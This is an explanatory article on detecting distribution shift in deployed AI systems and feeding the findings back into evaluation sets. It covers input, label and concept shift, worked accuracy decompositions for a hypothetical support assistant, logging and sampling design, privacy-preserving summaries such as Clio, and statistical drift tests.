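# Detecting distribution shift in deployed AI systems and feeding findings back to evaluation

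## Why test scores stop describing a deployed system

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test an AI system and the data the system receives in use. Most claims about how well a system works come from a test its developers ran before release, on examples they chose at the time. Those examples stay fixed while customers, seasons and company rules change, so after a few months the test result may describe only the earlier conditions. Engineers therefore monitor the system after release and use what they learn to rebuild the test.

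An evaluation set is a fixed collection of inputs, with correct answers or grading rules, that a team uses to score a system. A score of 90% is an average over that collection, so adding easy questions would raise it without improving the system. The score applies to that particular mix of inputs, which people tend to leave out when they quote it.

Monitoring supplies evidence about the inputs that users send now. Tests before release mostly cannot, because, as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes, they run in controlled environments. But live inputs come without correct answers, so somebody has to judge whether an output was right or wait for an outcome that settles it. These judgements, called labels, are slow and expensive to get. Monitoring also falls well short of what is needed, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment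 Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

### A support assistant that scores 90%

A hypothetical customer-support assistant answers 100,000 queries a day. Half of its evaluation set is billing questions, and it gets 95% of those right. The score is the average accuracy across categories, weighted by each category's share of the questions. The table shows this calculation for the evaluation set, for live traffic some months later, and for the same live traffic after the company has changed its cancellation policy.

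| Query type | Evaluation mix | Live mix | Live mix, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% × 95 = 47.5 | 30% × 95 = 28.5 | 30% × 95 = 28.5 |
| Technical | 30% × 85 = 25.5 | 40% × 85 = 34.0 | 40% × 85 = 34.0 |
| Cancellation | 15% × 90 = 13.5 | 10% × 90 = 9.0 | 10% × 60 = 6.0 |
| Other | 5% × 70 = 3.5 | 20% × 70 = 14.0 | 20% × 70 = 14.0 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |

The assistant is no less accurate on any type of query in the live mix than in the evaluation mix, but it gives 14,500 wrong answers a day instead of the 10,000 the test score implied. Its overall accuracy is 4.5 points lower because the mix of queries changed. The "other" queries account for 3.0 of those points, since their share grew by 15 points and their accuracy is 20 points below the old average. The smaller share of billing questions accounts for another 1.0 point, and the larger share of technical questions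 for 0.5.

A change in the mix of questions can also raise accuracy. If ten percentage points of traffic had moved from technical to billing questions instead, accuracy would have risen to 91.0%. The narrower term "harmful shift" therefore covers only shifts that raise the error rate by more than a tolerance the team set in advance.

The mix of requests to deployed systems does shift by amounts of this order. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on its Claude.ai chat service in three months, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter breaks explain some of the fall in coursework, and an influx of more casual users also changed the mix. Anthropic's June report (2026) put personal use at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and found tax questions eight times as common on the day before the US filing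 deadline as on an average day in May. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found a slower trend, with messages unrelated to work growing from 53% to more than 70% of usage. Some of these shifts, such as the weekend rise in personal use, reverse within days. The figures describe what people ask for and don't show whether the error rate changed too.

### Input shift, label shift and concept shift

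Write x for an input and y for its right answer. P(x) describes how often each input arrives, P(y) how often each answer is the right one, and P(y|x) how likely y is to be right once x is known. One can split the joint distribution of inputs and answers in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) distinguishes the kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

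In input shift, usually called covariate shift in the literature, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software package for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images that then has to work in fog. A truck in fog is still a truck, but the detector has seen few trucks in fog. The support assistant's change of mix is also input shift.

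In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The standard example, which Dolin and colleagues also use, is flu season, when more patients have flu but flu causes the same symptoms as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever and a cough. If 5% of patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has flu with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. If 40% have it, the probability is about 73%. P(y|x) has changed a lot even though the disease has not, so a model that learned its probabilities in summer needs recalibrating in winter.

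In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, so P(y|x) changes directly rather than as a result of another shift. For example, after a new medical guideline, the same patient with the same readings should get a different recommendation. The same thing happens with the assistant's cancellation queries. Customers type the same sentence as last month, but the reply that was correct then is now wrong.

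These definitions can overlap. If two classes have no inputs in common, a change in their proportions leaves P(y|x) unchanged and so counts as both label shift and input shift. González and colleagues remove the overlap by requiring input shift to change P(x|y) as well. That doesn't help someone monitoring unlabelled queries, who can observe only P(x), which both kinds of shift normally change. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be distinguished from the data alone. Definitions of concept shift also differ. Dolin and colleagues require the distribution of inputs to stay fixed, while González and colleagues do not. The looser definition is more useful for deployed systems, where the mix of inputs rarely stays fixed while the rules change.

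Concept shift is the hardest of the three to catch, because the inputs may look exactly as they did before. It may also do the most harm. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that found it to be the main source of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. If that holds for most deployed systems, a team that monitors only the inputs will miss the main cause of decline.

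### Splitting the fall into mix and answers

The assistant has lost 7.5 points in all. To divide the loss, let p be a category's share of the evaluation set and q its share of live traffic, and let a and b be its accuracy before and after the policy change. Summing over the categories:

change = Σ (q − p) × a + Σ q × (b − a) = −4.5 − 3.0 = −7.5

The first sum gives the effect of changing the mix at the old accuracies, and the second gives the effect of changing the accuracies on the new mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for average loss instead of accuracy, so its signs are reversed.

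The split depends on the order in which the changes are applied. If the cancellation accuracy changes first, while cancellations still make up 15% of queries, the policy accounts for 4.5 points of the drop and the mix for only 3.0. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing rates between populations, such as the death rates of two populations with different age structures. Her two-part version weights by the averages of the two groups, which here would assign 3.75 points to each cause. Her three-part version adds a separate interaction term. With the original evaluation figures as the baseline, it gives −4.5 points for the mix, −4.5 for the policy and +1.5 for the interaction, which is positive because the category that got worse also became rarer.

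None of these splits is the true one, but taking the mix first is practical for monitoring because a team can compute that part from category counts and old test results, before anyone has labelled a new query.

That calculation assumes the old accuracies still apply to the new inputs, which is doubtful for the "other" category. If the company has launched a product since the test, many of those queries may concern something that appears nowhere in the evaluation set, and the 70% is then a guess. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing old and new behaviour only on the kinds of input that both datasets contain. Their method divides a loss into three terms:

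- the part that comes from hard but familiar inputs becoming more common
- the part that comes from changed answers on the shared inputs
- the part that comes from inputs that were rare or absent before

A model that predicts whether people have a job reached 70% accuracy on data from West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people the model already predicted poorly, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If it has kinds of people who were rare in the training data, someone should survey them. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the model needs new labels or additional variables.

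Reweighting the assistant's old category scores to the live mix gives 85.5%, which accounts for the change in mix but not the change in policy. The evaluation set still contains the old cancellation answers, so the assistant will continue to score 90% on those queries. Once engineers teach it the new policy, its correct replies will count as wrong under the same answer key.

The overall average also makes the policy problem look small. Accuracy on cancellations fell by 30 points, and wrong answers there rose from 1,000 to 4,000 a day, but overall accuracy fell by only 3 points because cancellations are a tenth of the traffic. To address this, Singh and colleagues designed a method that tests whether any subgroup above a chosen minimum size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the answers.

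### When the system changes or the pipeline breaks

Accuracy also depends on the system itself. A developer may install a new model version, reword the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) or replace a tool the model uses. The outputs can then get worse even though the inputs and their correct answers haven't changed. None of the three kinds of shift has occurred, but users make similar complaints.

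Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a case in its coding agent. In early March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. In April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to keep replies short had passed weeks of testing, and engineers found that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

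Faults in the infrastructure around a model can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Both accounts come from the company that made the errors, which had an incentive to describe its tests more favorably.

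A broken data pipeline can look even more like input shift. Suppose an update to the invented company's web form cuts every query off after 200 characters. The recorded queries become shorter and accuracy falls, although customers are writing the same things as before. If the fault affects only the logging, the recorded queries change just as much, but the answers are as good as before. González and colleagues class a damaged sensor as a form of input shift, which is reasonable for their purpose of estimating class proportions. An engineer who treated the broken form that way would collect and label thousands of truncated queries instead of repairing the form.

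### The loop from live traffic back to the evaluation set

Keeping the test in line with use takes six steps, each of which relies on the one before.

1. The team records what the assistant receives and produces, together with the versions of the model, prompt and tools. These records are its telemetry.
2. It detects change by comparing current records with a reference window, a sample of past data, usually with a statistical test. The growth of "other" queries would show up here. The new cancellation policy probably would not.
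3. It judges harm by estimating whether the error rate has risen beyond the tolerance, which takes at least some labels.
4. It looks for the cause and collects new examples where the losses are, in this case among "other" queries and cancellations.
5. It updates the evaluation set with the new examples, the live proportions and the corrected cancellation answers. One part, the anchor set, stays unchanged so that scores remain comparable over time.
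6. It checks the new score against a fresh labelled sample of live traffic. If nobody has yet repaired the assistant, the two should agree at about 82.5%. A test score of 85.5% would suggest that the proportions are right and the old cancellation answers are still in the key.

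## What the deployed system must record

Every later step of the loop uses data that the team chose in advance to store. If a team learns in December that refund answers went wrong in November, it can't find out which policy page the assistant had retrieved unless the system recorded it at the time. It therefore makes sense to choose what to record by working out which fields each later task needs.

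### One record, field by field

The table shows one full record from the hypothetical support assistant. A customer asks about a refund a week after the company ended partial refunds, and the assistant answers using the old policy. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

| Field | Value in this record | What the team cannot do without it |
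|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 14:32:08 UTC | Match a fall in accuracy to a release, a policy change or a weekend |
| Conversation, turn and trace identifiers | c-48213, turn 3, t-90577 | Put the reply back into its conversation or join it to other services' logs |
| Input | "And if I cancel today, do I get the rest back?" | Label the reply or reuse the case in the evaluation set |
| Description of the input | Cancellation (labeller version 4, confidence 0.91) | Count the mix of queries without rereading them |
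| Embedding | 768 numbers from embedding model e-2 | Find new topics that no category covers |
| Output | "Yes, we refund the unused days." | Judge whether the answer was right |
| Confidence in the answer | Unavailable | Pick out doubtful replies or estimate accuracy from scores |
| Model | Requested support-large, reported support-large-0911 | Tell a new model from a new mix of queries |
| Prompt, tools and settings | Prompt 37, account lookup 2.4, policy search 1.8, temperature 0.2 | Trace a fault to a release |
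| Tool calls and errors | Lookup: monthly plan, renewed 3 November. Search: policy page dated 2 June. No errors | Tell bad reasoning from bad information |
| Refusal and finish reason | No refusal, normal finish | Notice that the assistant has begun turning customers away |
| User group | Consumer, web form, English | Find a loss that affects one group |
| User feedback | None | Find likely failures cheaply |
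| Sampling probability | 0.10 | Convert logged counts into shares of all traffic |

In this case the tool calls explain the error. The policy search returned a page from June, so the model gave a reasonable answer from an outdated document. If the system had recorded only the question and the answer, an engineer would know that the reply was wrong but not why, and might spend a week rewriting the prompt.

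The record includes both the model name requested and the name the provider reported, because a provider can change the model behind a name. The system for auditing AI agents described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both names for the same reason. The settings matter because a model's reply is partly random, and settings such as the temperature control how random it is. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each reply as one draw from a distribution that depends on the model, the prompt and the settings. If one of these changes without being recorded, someone comparing October's replies with November's would be comparing two different systems without knowing it.

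Refusals need their own field because most software counts a polite refusal as a success, since the model returned text, no error occurred and the reply ended normally. Customer feedback is useful, but it can't serve as a label of correctness because customers may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they dislike, such as "no refund", and most give no feedback at all.

Standard tools record only some of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a draft standard for logging calls to generative models, from an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share. It covers the requested and responding models, the conversation identifier, errors, finish reasons, temperature and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Recording messages, system instructions and tool definitions is opt-in, and the standard warns that messages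 are likely to contain personal information. Its fields for a model call do not include prompt version, confidence, user group, feedback or sampling probability. A team that installs such a tool and keeps the defaults will know what the assistant costs and how many tokens it uses, but very little about whether its answers are right.

### Free text, long conversations and outside tools

A conventional classifier, such as one that screens loan applications, takes a fixed set of columns and returns a class with a score, so its log is usually a table. A support assistant takes whatever the customer types, and the team has to convert that text into categories or embeddings before comparing it statistically. Either conversion depends on another model, so the record should include that model's version. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, and a team that has deleted the text can't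 recompute the old ones.

The query in the example record also makes no sense alone. A reviewer needs the two earlier turns to know what "the rest" refers to and that the customer has a monthly plan. Storing a conversation identifier and joining the turns afterwards usually works, but the application may have shortened or summarised the earlier turns before it called the model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* avoids this problem by logging the complete context assembled before each call and the exact request sent to the provider. Such a log should make it easy to find faults like the Claude Code bug, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning but could leave the conversation on the user's screen looking complete.

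The right action for an agent that uses tools also depends on the state of the world outside the conversation. For example, a customer's plan may have lapsed by next week, so rerunning the same query would be a different test. The record must therefore include what each tool returned at the time. The auditing system also logs tool definitions and changes to the agent's memory and files. *AgentTrace* (2026), a proposed logging format, adds the reasoning an agent writes out before acting.

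*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. The example record shows that the lookup returned "monthly plan", but the account database could have been wrong. The review also treats permissions as a separate kind of information. A log can name the agent that issued a refund without showing that the agent was allowed to issue it.

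Confidence is the field most likely to stay empty. A confidence score is well calibrated if, among 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9, about 900 are right. Classifiers produce a score for every answer, although it may be badly calibrated. Language models often return only text, and where a provider does supply probabilities, they apply to individual tokens. "Yes" may have a low probability only because the model could also have started with "Certainly" and given the same answer about the refund. When there is no score for the whole answer, the record should contain "unavailable", since a zero would lower the average. The 0.91 in the example is the labeller's confidence that the query concerns a cancellation, not that the answer is right.

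Parts of a record also tend to be stored in different places. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. A shared trace identifier, passed along with the request, would make those logs easy to join. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives an example close to the support assistant, in which two log lines carry the same identifier. The first records that a policy agent's output does not match the expected refund format, and the second records that the refund service rejected a request with an invalid format. An engineer who had only the second line would probably start with the refund service instead of the policy agent.

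Joining logs can't restore fields that the system didn't record. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares trace formats, including SWE-smith, which keeps messages but no timing or token counts, and AgentX, which keeps timing and token counts but no messages. SWE-smith traces could help a team judge answers, and AgentX traces could help it find slow requests, but to learn whether slow requests get worse answers, the team needs messages and timing for the same request.

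### Which queries to keep

The simplest policy is to log everything. At an assumed 20 kilobytes per record, the support assistant's 100,000 daily queries would fill 2 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. The team could then go back to any query, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. The larger drawback is that this creates a second copy of everything customers typed. The team would also still have to sample replies for labeling, since nobody is going to label 100,000 a day.

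Suppose instead that the company keeps a uniform random sample of 1,900 queries a day. Each proportion in the sample estimates the corresponding proportion in the traffic without correction. But only about 190 of the records are cancellations. If the assistant gets 40% of those wrong, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its sampling error) is 3.6 percentage points, even if reviewers label every record. A fault that affects 50 queries a day would leave no record on 38% of days.

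The company could also sample more heavily where it expects problems, by keeping 10% of cancellations and 1% of everything else. That yields 1,000 cancellations and 900 other queries, again 1,900 in total. The standard error for cancellations falls to 1.5 points, but the standard error for all queries combined rises from 0.9 points to 1.1.

The sample no longer looks like the traffic, however. Under the new policy the assistant gets 40% of cancellations and 15% of all other queries wrong, so the log contains about 400 + 135 = 535 wrong answers, or 28% of its records. The true error rate is 17.5%. To recover it, the team weights each record by the inverse of its sampling probability π, a standard method in survey statistics. With e equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

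error rate = Σ (e / π) / Σ (1 / π) = (400 × 10 + 135 × 100) / (1,000 × 10 + 900 × 100) = 17.5%

This calculation requires the stored probability. The team could try to reconstruct it from the sampling rules, but rules change and overlap. If one rule keeps 10% of cancellations and a second independently keeps half of all queries with negative feedback, a cancellation with negative feedback enters the log with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A rule change can also look like a change in customers. If engineers raise the sampling rate for cancellations from 1% to 10%, cancellations rise from 10% to 53% of the log, even though customers are sending the same mix of queries.

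Weighting can't correct for queries that had no chance of being selected. If a filter drops every message shorter than five words, the sample contains no such messages to weight. A small uniform sample of all traffic, kept alongside the weighted one, guards against this.

To favour records of cancellation queries or refusals, the system has to hold every record briefly and choose which to keep after the reply. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a call begins, so that software can decide then whether to keep the record. These are the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port, none of which shows whether the query concerns a cancellation or the reply will be a refusal.

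A team must also decide whether to sample replies or conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) used both methods to study conversations with Anthropic's Claude.ai. Sampling replies gives longer conversations more weight, while sampling conversations weights them equally. If 80% of the support assistant's conversations had two replies and 20% had twelve, the long conversations would produce 60% of the replies. Long conversations may well be the ones in which the assistant is failing, so a team that switched methods between two months could mistake the effect of the switch for a decline in performance.

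### What privacy costs

Privacy rules often give companies a reason to store less than the full record. A company can choose among several levels of detail, but each step away from the raw text makes some later work impossible. Another invented example is the message "My daughter Ana's account was charged €49 on 3 May, after I cancelled on 1 May."

Logging the raw text of messages makes any later analysis of them possible, including relabelling them after the categories change. It also lets anyone with access to the log read private details, such as a named person's finances.

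Redaction replaces the identifying details, leaving something like "My daughter's account was charged on [date], after I cancelled on [date]." A reviewer can see this is a billing complaint but can no longer check whether the charge fell within the company's notice period. Redaction software can also miss details, such as an unusual name.

A company can go further and have a model assign labels inside the protected environment, so that only labels such as "billing, complaint, English, 10 to 20 words" leave it. Microsoft does this in ProxyDrift. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as recording 21 such descriptors per interaction, with confidence scores and an "Unknown" value. Labels are good for counting, but someone has to choose the categories beforehand, and a new kind of complaint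 will be labelled "other". If the company has deleted the text, nobody can find out what those complaints were about.

The last option is to release only a description and count for each group of similar messages, such as "customers dispute charges made after they cancelled, 340 conversations". This can reveal a topic nobody had thought of, but the team has no individual cases to label and can't link a group to a prompt version or a failed tool call unless someone ran that breakdown before release.

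The support company might combine these choices by keeping raw text for 30 days where only a few authorised reviewers can read it, and keeping labels and version numbers for two years. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* include an optional event that stores inputs and outputs separately from the rest of the trace, which makes it easier to set different access rules for each. The team then has 30 days to notice a problem and label examples of it before the text is deleted.

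### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio in 2024 to study its traffic in such groups without staff reading the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe the system as follows.

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code supplies simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
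3. Clio converts the answers to one question into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a chosen number of centres.
4. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description.
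6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
7. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts browse as a tree or a map.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics to the right broad category. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

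The minimum sizes in step 4 provide much of the privacy protection, but they also hide problems a monitoring team would want to see. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. New problems are also rare at first. Suppose the support company analysed 10,000 conversations a week with a minimum of 50 per cluster. A fault that appeared in 40 conversations one week and 60 the next would show up only in the second week, and would look as if it had just begun. If one large business customer had 3,000 failed conversations through a single account, the minimum number of accounts would remove that cluster despite its size.

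For safety investigations, Anthropic ran Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This arrangement is also sensible for quality monitoring, provided the company is willing to give a few people that access.

Researchers outside Anthropic have since used Clio, now named Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Badly worded questions put conversations in misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but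 this test set did not match the deployment. It contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked on it failed on the real data.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows between October and November may only reflect a different division of the same conversations. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains. The appendix also warns that if a question forces the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however minor, so the resulting clusters can't serve as an error rate. The published accuracy figures don't cover such questions because they come from tests on topics.

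How well the summaries protect users is in dispute. Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any user in two weeks with the pilot's clusters. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that layered protections of this kind could leak private details and do not amount to a formal guarantee. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future studies, which should improve privacy but will hide more of the small groups in which a new fault first appears.

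### When the records themselves are wrong

A log field can go empty without anyone noticing, because the assistant keeps working and records keep arriving. For example, if an update renames the field for tool errors and the dashboard still reads the old name, the dashboard will show zero errors even if tools are failing. The OpenTelemetry standard is still in development and has more than one version in use, so such mismatches are a realistic risk. Tracking the daily share of empty values in each field, split by software version, should reveal the fault as a sudden jump. A team can also send a few test queries with known properties through the live system each day and check that the right values appear in the log.

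A change to the labeller can look like a change in the customers. Suppose version 5 of the support company's labeller moves messages like "I cancelled but you still charged me" from billing to cancellation, and these messages make up a tenth of billing queries. Billing falls from 30% to 27% of traffic and cancellation rises from 10% to 13%, although customers are asking the same things as before. The whole shift appears on the day of the update, and the query embeddings don't change. To confirm the cause, the team can run both versions on the same stored queries. If only labels leave the protected environment, both versions have to run inside it for a while, and the team must arrange that before the switch. Levit and colleagues merged, split and redefined categories while developing ProxyDrift, so changes like this are ordinary maintenance.

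Consent rules cause a subtler error because the records can misrepresent overall use even when each one is accurate. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude Anthropic's business customers. For METR's study of Anthropic's coding agent, the company sampled only consumer users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. These rules are reasonable, but professional programmers on company accounts may use the agent quite differently.

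In the support example, suppose that a quarter of the queries come from business customers whose contracts forbid logging. The assistant answers 76.5% of their queries correctly and 84.5% of everyone else's, so its true overall accuracy is 82.5%. Accuracy measured from the log will be 84.5% however many records the log holds, and weighting can't correct this because the missing customers had a sampling probability of zero. If the contracts allow it, the company can count queries by user group without storing any text, then compare those counts with the log to see which groups are missing. To measure the assistant's accuracy for the missing customers, the company would need some of them to agree to have their conversations reviewed.

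## Testing whether the inputs have changed

Any two random samples of queries differ a little, so a team that compares current traffic with a reference window usually runs a two-sample test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. A team that raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5% will raise one in about 1 in 20 comparisons when nothing has changed. Its false alarm rate will be higher than that, because an alarm about a real but harmless shift also counts as a false alarm.

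Before running a test, the team has to choose a reference window, a representation of the queries, a measure of difference, the length of the current window and a threshold for the alarm.

### Choosing the reference

A team that wants to know whether its test score still describes use would naturally compare current traffic with its evaluation set, but many evaluation sets never resembled the traffic. If the support company deliberately included rare and difficult questions in its set, the comparison will raise an alarm every day from the start. A sensitive test will also detect any tidying that staff did to the wording.

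Last month's traffic doesn't have this problem, since it came through the same web form and logging software. A difference is therefore more likely to reflect something recent. But this reference changes along with the traffic, so comparing against it can miss gradual shifts. Suppose the assistant's queries had moved from the evaluation mix to the live mix in ten equal monthly steps. The population stability index, a measure explained below, would be 0.36 over the whole period but would never exceed 0.006 between consecutive months.

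A fixed sample of real traffic from around the time of the last evaluation avoids both problems. The team could compare each week's traffic with that sample to find slow change and with last month's traffic to find sudden change. The support company deletes raw text after 30 days, so it has to compute whatever it wants to compare before then.

Regular cycles complicate any choice of reference. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) summarises 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and mentions that use differs between weekdays and weekends and that Valentine's Day questions spike each February. The full paper, by Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), found that use also depends on the device, and that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour and in every month. A rise in the share of phone users could therefore look like a new interest in health.

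The simplest remedy is to compare new inputs with old inputs collected under the same conditions, such as the same weekday or type of device. This works when there are only a few conditions to match. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a more general method for matching many conditions. The monitoring team specifies a context that is allowed to change, such as the time of day or the weather. For each context in the current data, the method estimates how much the new inputs differ from old inputs in the same context, then averages those differences. To obtain a p-value, it repeatedly reassigns the labels "old" and "new" at random, with probabilities that depend on the context. A night-time batch therefore doesn't raise an alarm merely because the reference data also includes daytime inputs.

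Cobb and Van Looveren argue that the common alternative, making the detector less sensitive, also hides changes that matter. Their own method can also miss such changes, because the detector ignores changes in anything the team puts in the context. If the support company put query category in the context, the detector would miss the growth of "other" queries and react only to changes within categories, such as questions about a new product.

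### Representing a query

A test needs numbers or categories, and the choice between them limits which changes it can find. Category shares take little computation and are easy to explain. A product manager who hears that "other" has grown from 5% to 20% of queries knows where to look. But category shares don't show when customers start asking about different things within a category.

Embeddings can show this, but their individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so the team learns little about what changed from an alarm based on them. Simple descriptors such as length, language and number of turns fall in between, and they are useful for finding broken forms and pipelines.

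For a classifier, the team can also use the model's own outputs. DataEval offers a detector that computes the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The detector then tests whether the predictions are less certain than they were on the reference data. It avoids some useless alarms because a change in lighting that leaves the predictions confident won't trigger it. But it also misses inputs that the model confidently gets wrong.

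### Measuring a change in the mix

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two sets of proportions through their average. Let p be a category's share in the reference, q its share now, and m = (p + q) / 2. Then:

distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m) )

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that have no category in common.

The population stability index comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether current applicants resemble the customers on whom they built a model:

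index = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The table applies both formulas to the invented support assistant.

| Query type | Evaluation mix | Live mix | Jensen–Shannon term | Stability index term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 30% | 0.018 | 0.102 |
| Technical | 30% | 40% | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Cancellation | 15% | 10% | 0.004 | 0.020 |
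| Other | 5% | 20% | 0.035 | 0.208 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0.062 | 0.359 |

The Jensen–Shannon distance is √0.062, or about 0.25, and the stability index is about 0.36. Billing changed by more percentage points, but the "other" queries contribute more than half of each sum because both measures give weight to relative change.

The same thing happens with real traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked what people used Bing Copilot for from April to September 2024. Simple information lookup fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and website navigation fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. With the five remaining purposes combined into one category, the stability index is about 0.15. Website navigation contributes more to the index than lookup does, although its share fell by less than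 four points.

Neither measure depends on the direction of the shift. If the assistant's traffic had moved from the live mix to the evaluation mix, neither result would have changed, but accuracy would have risen from 85.5% to 90.0%.

The stability index also becomes infinite when a category is present in one sample and absent from the other (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). A new product could easily cause this. A common workaround is to replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the index. If a new category takes 2% of traffic, a placeholder share of 0.01% adds 0.11 to the index and a placeholder of 0.0001% adds 0.20. The Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite because the average m is positive whenever either share is.

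### Testing lengths and embeddings

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic suits quantities with a natural order, such as the length of a query. Let F(x) be the share of queries no longer than x characters. The statistic is the largest gap between the old and new versions of this curve:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose 30% of the assistant's queries used to be longer than 200 characters, and the broken web form from the earlier example now cuts them off at that length. Below 200 characters the curves are the same. At 200 characters the old curve has reached 70% and the new one 100%, so D is 0.30. With 1,000 queries in each sample, any gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would easily detect this fault.

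The test is less sensitive to changes at the extremes. If 1% of queries became enormously long, the gap could hardly exceed 0.01. DataEval recommends the Anderson–Darling test for such cases because it gives more weight to the tails. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also makes little sense for unordered categories, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. For the assistant's four categories, D could be from 0.10 to 0.25 depending on the order of the list. A chi-squared test does not depend on the order, because it compares the count in each category with the count expected if the mix had not changed.

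Maximum mean discrepancy works on whole embeddings. It requires a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar queries and a low value to dissimilar ones. Its square is:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

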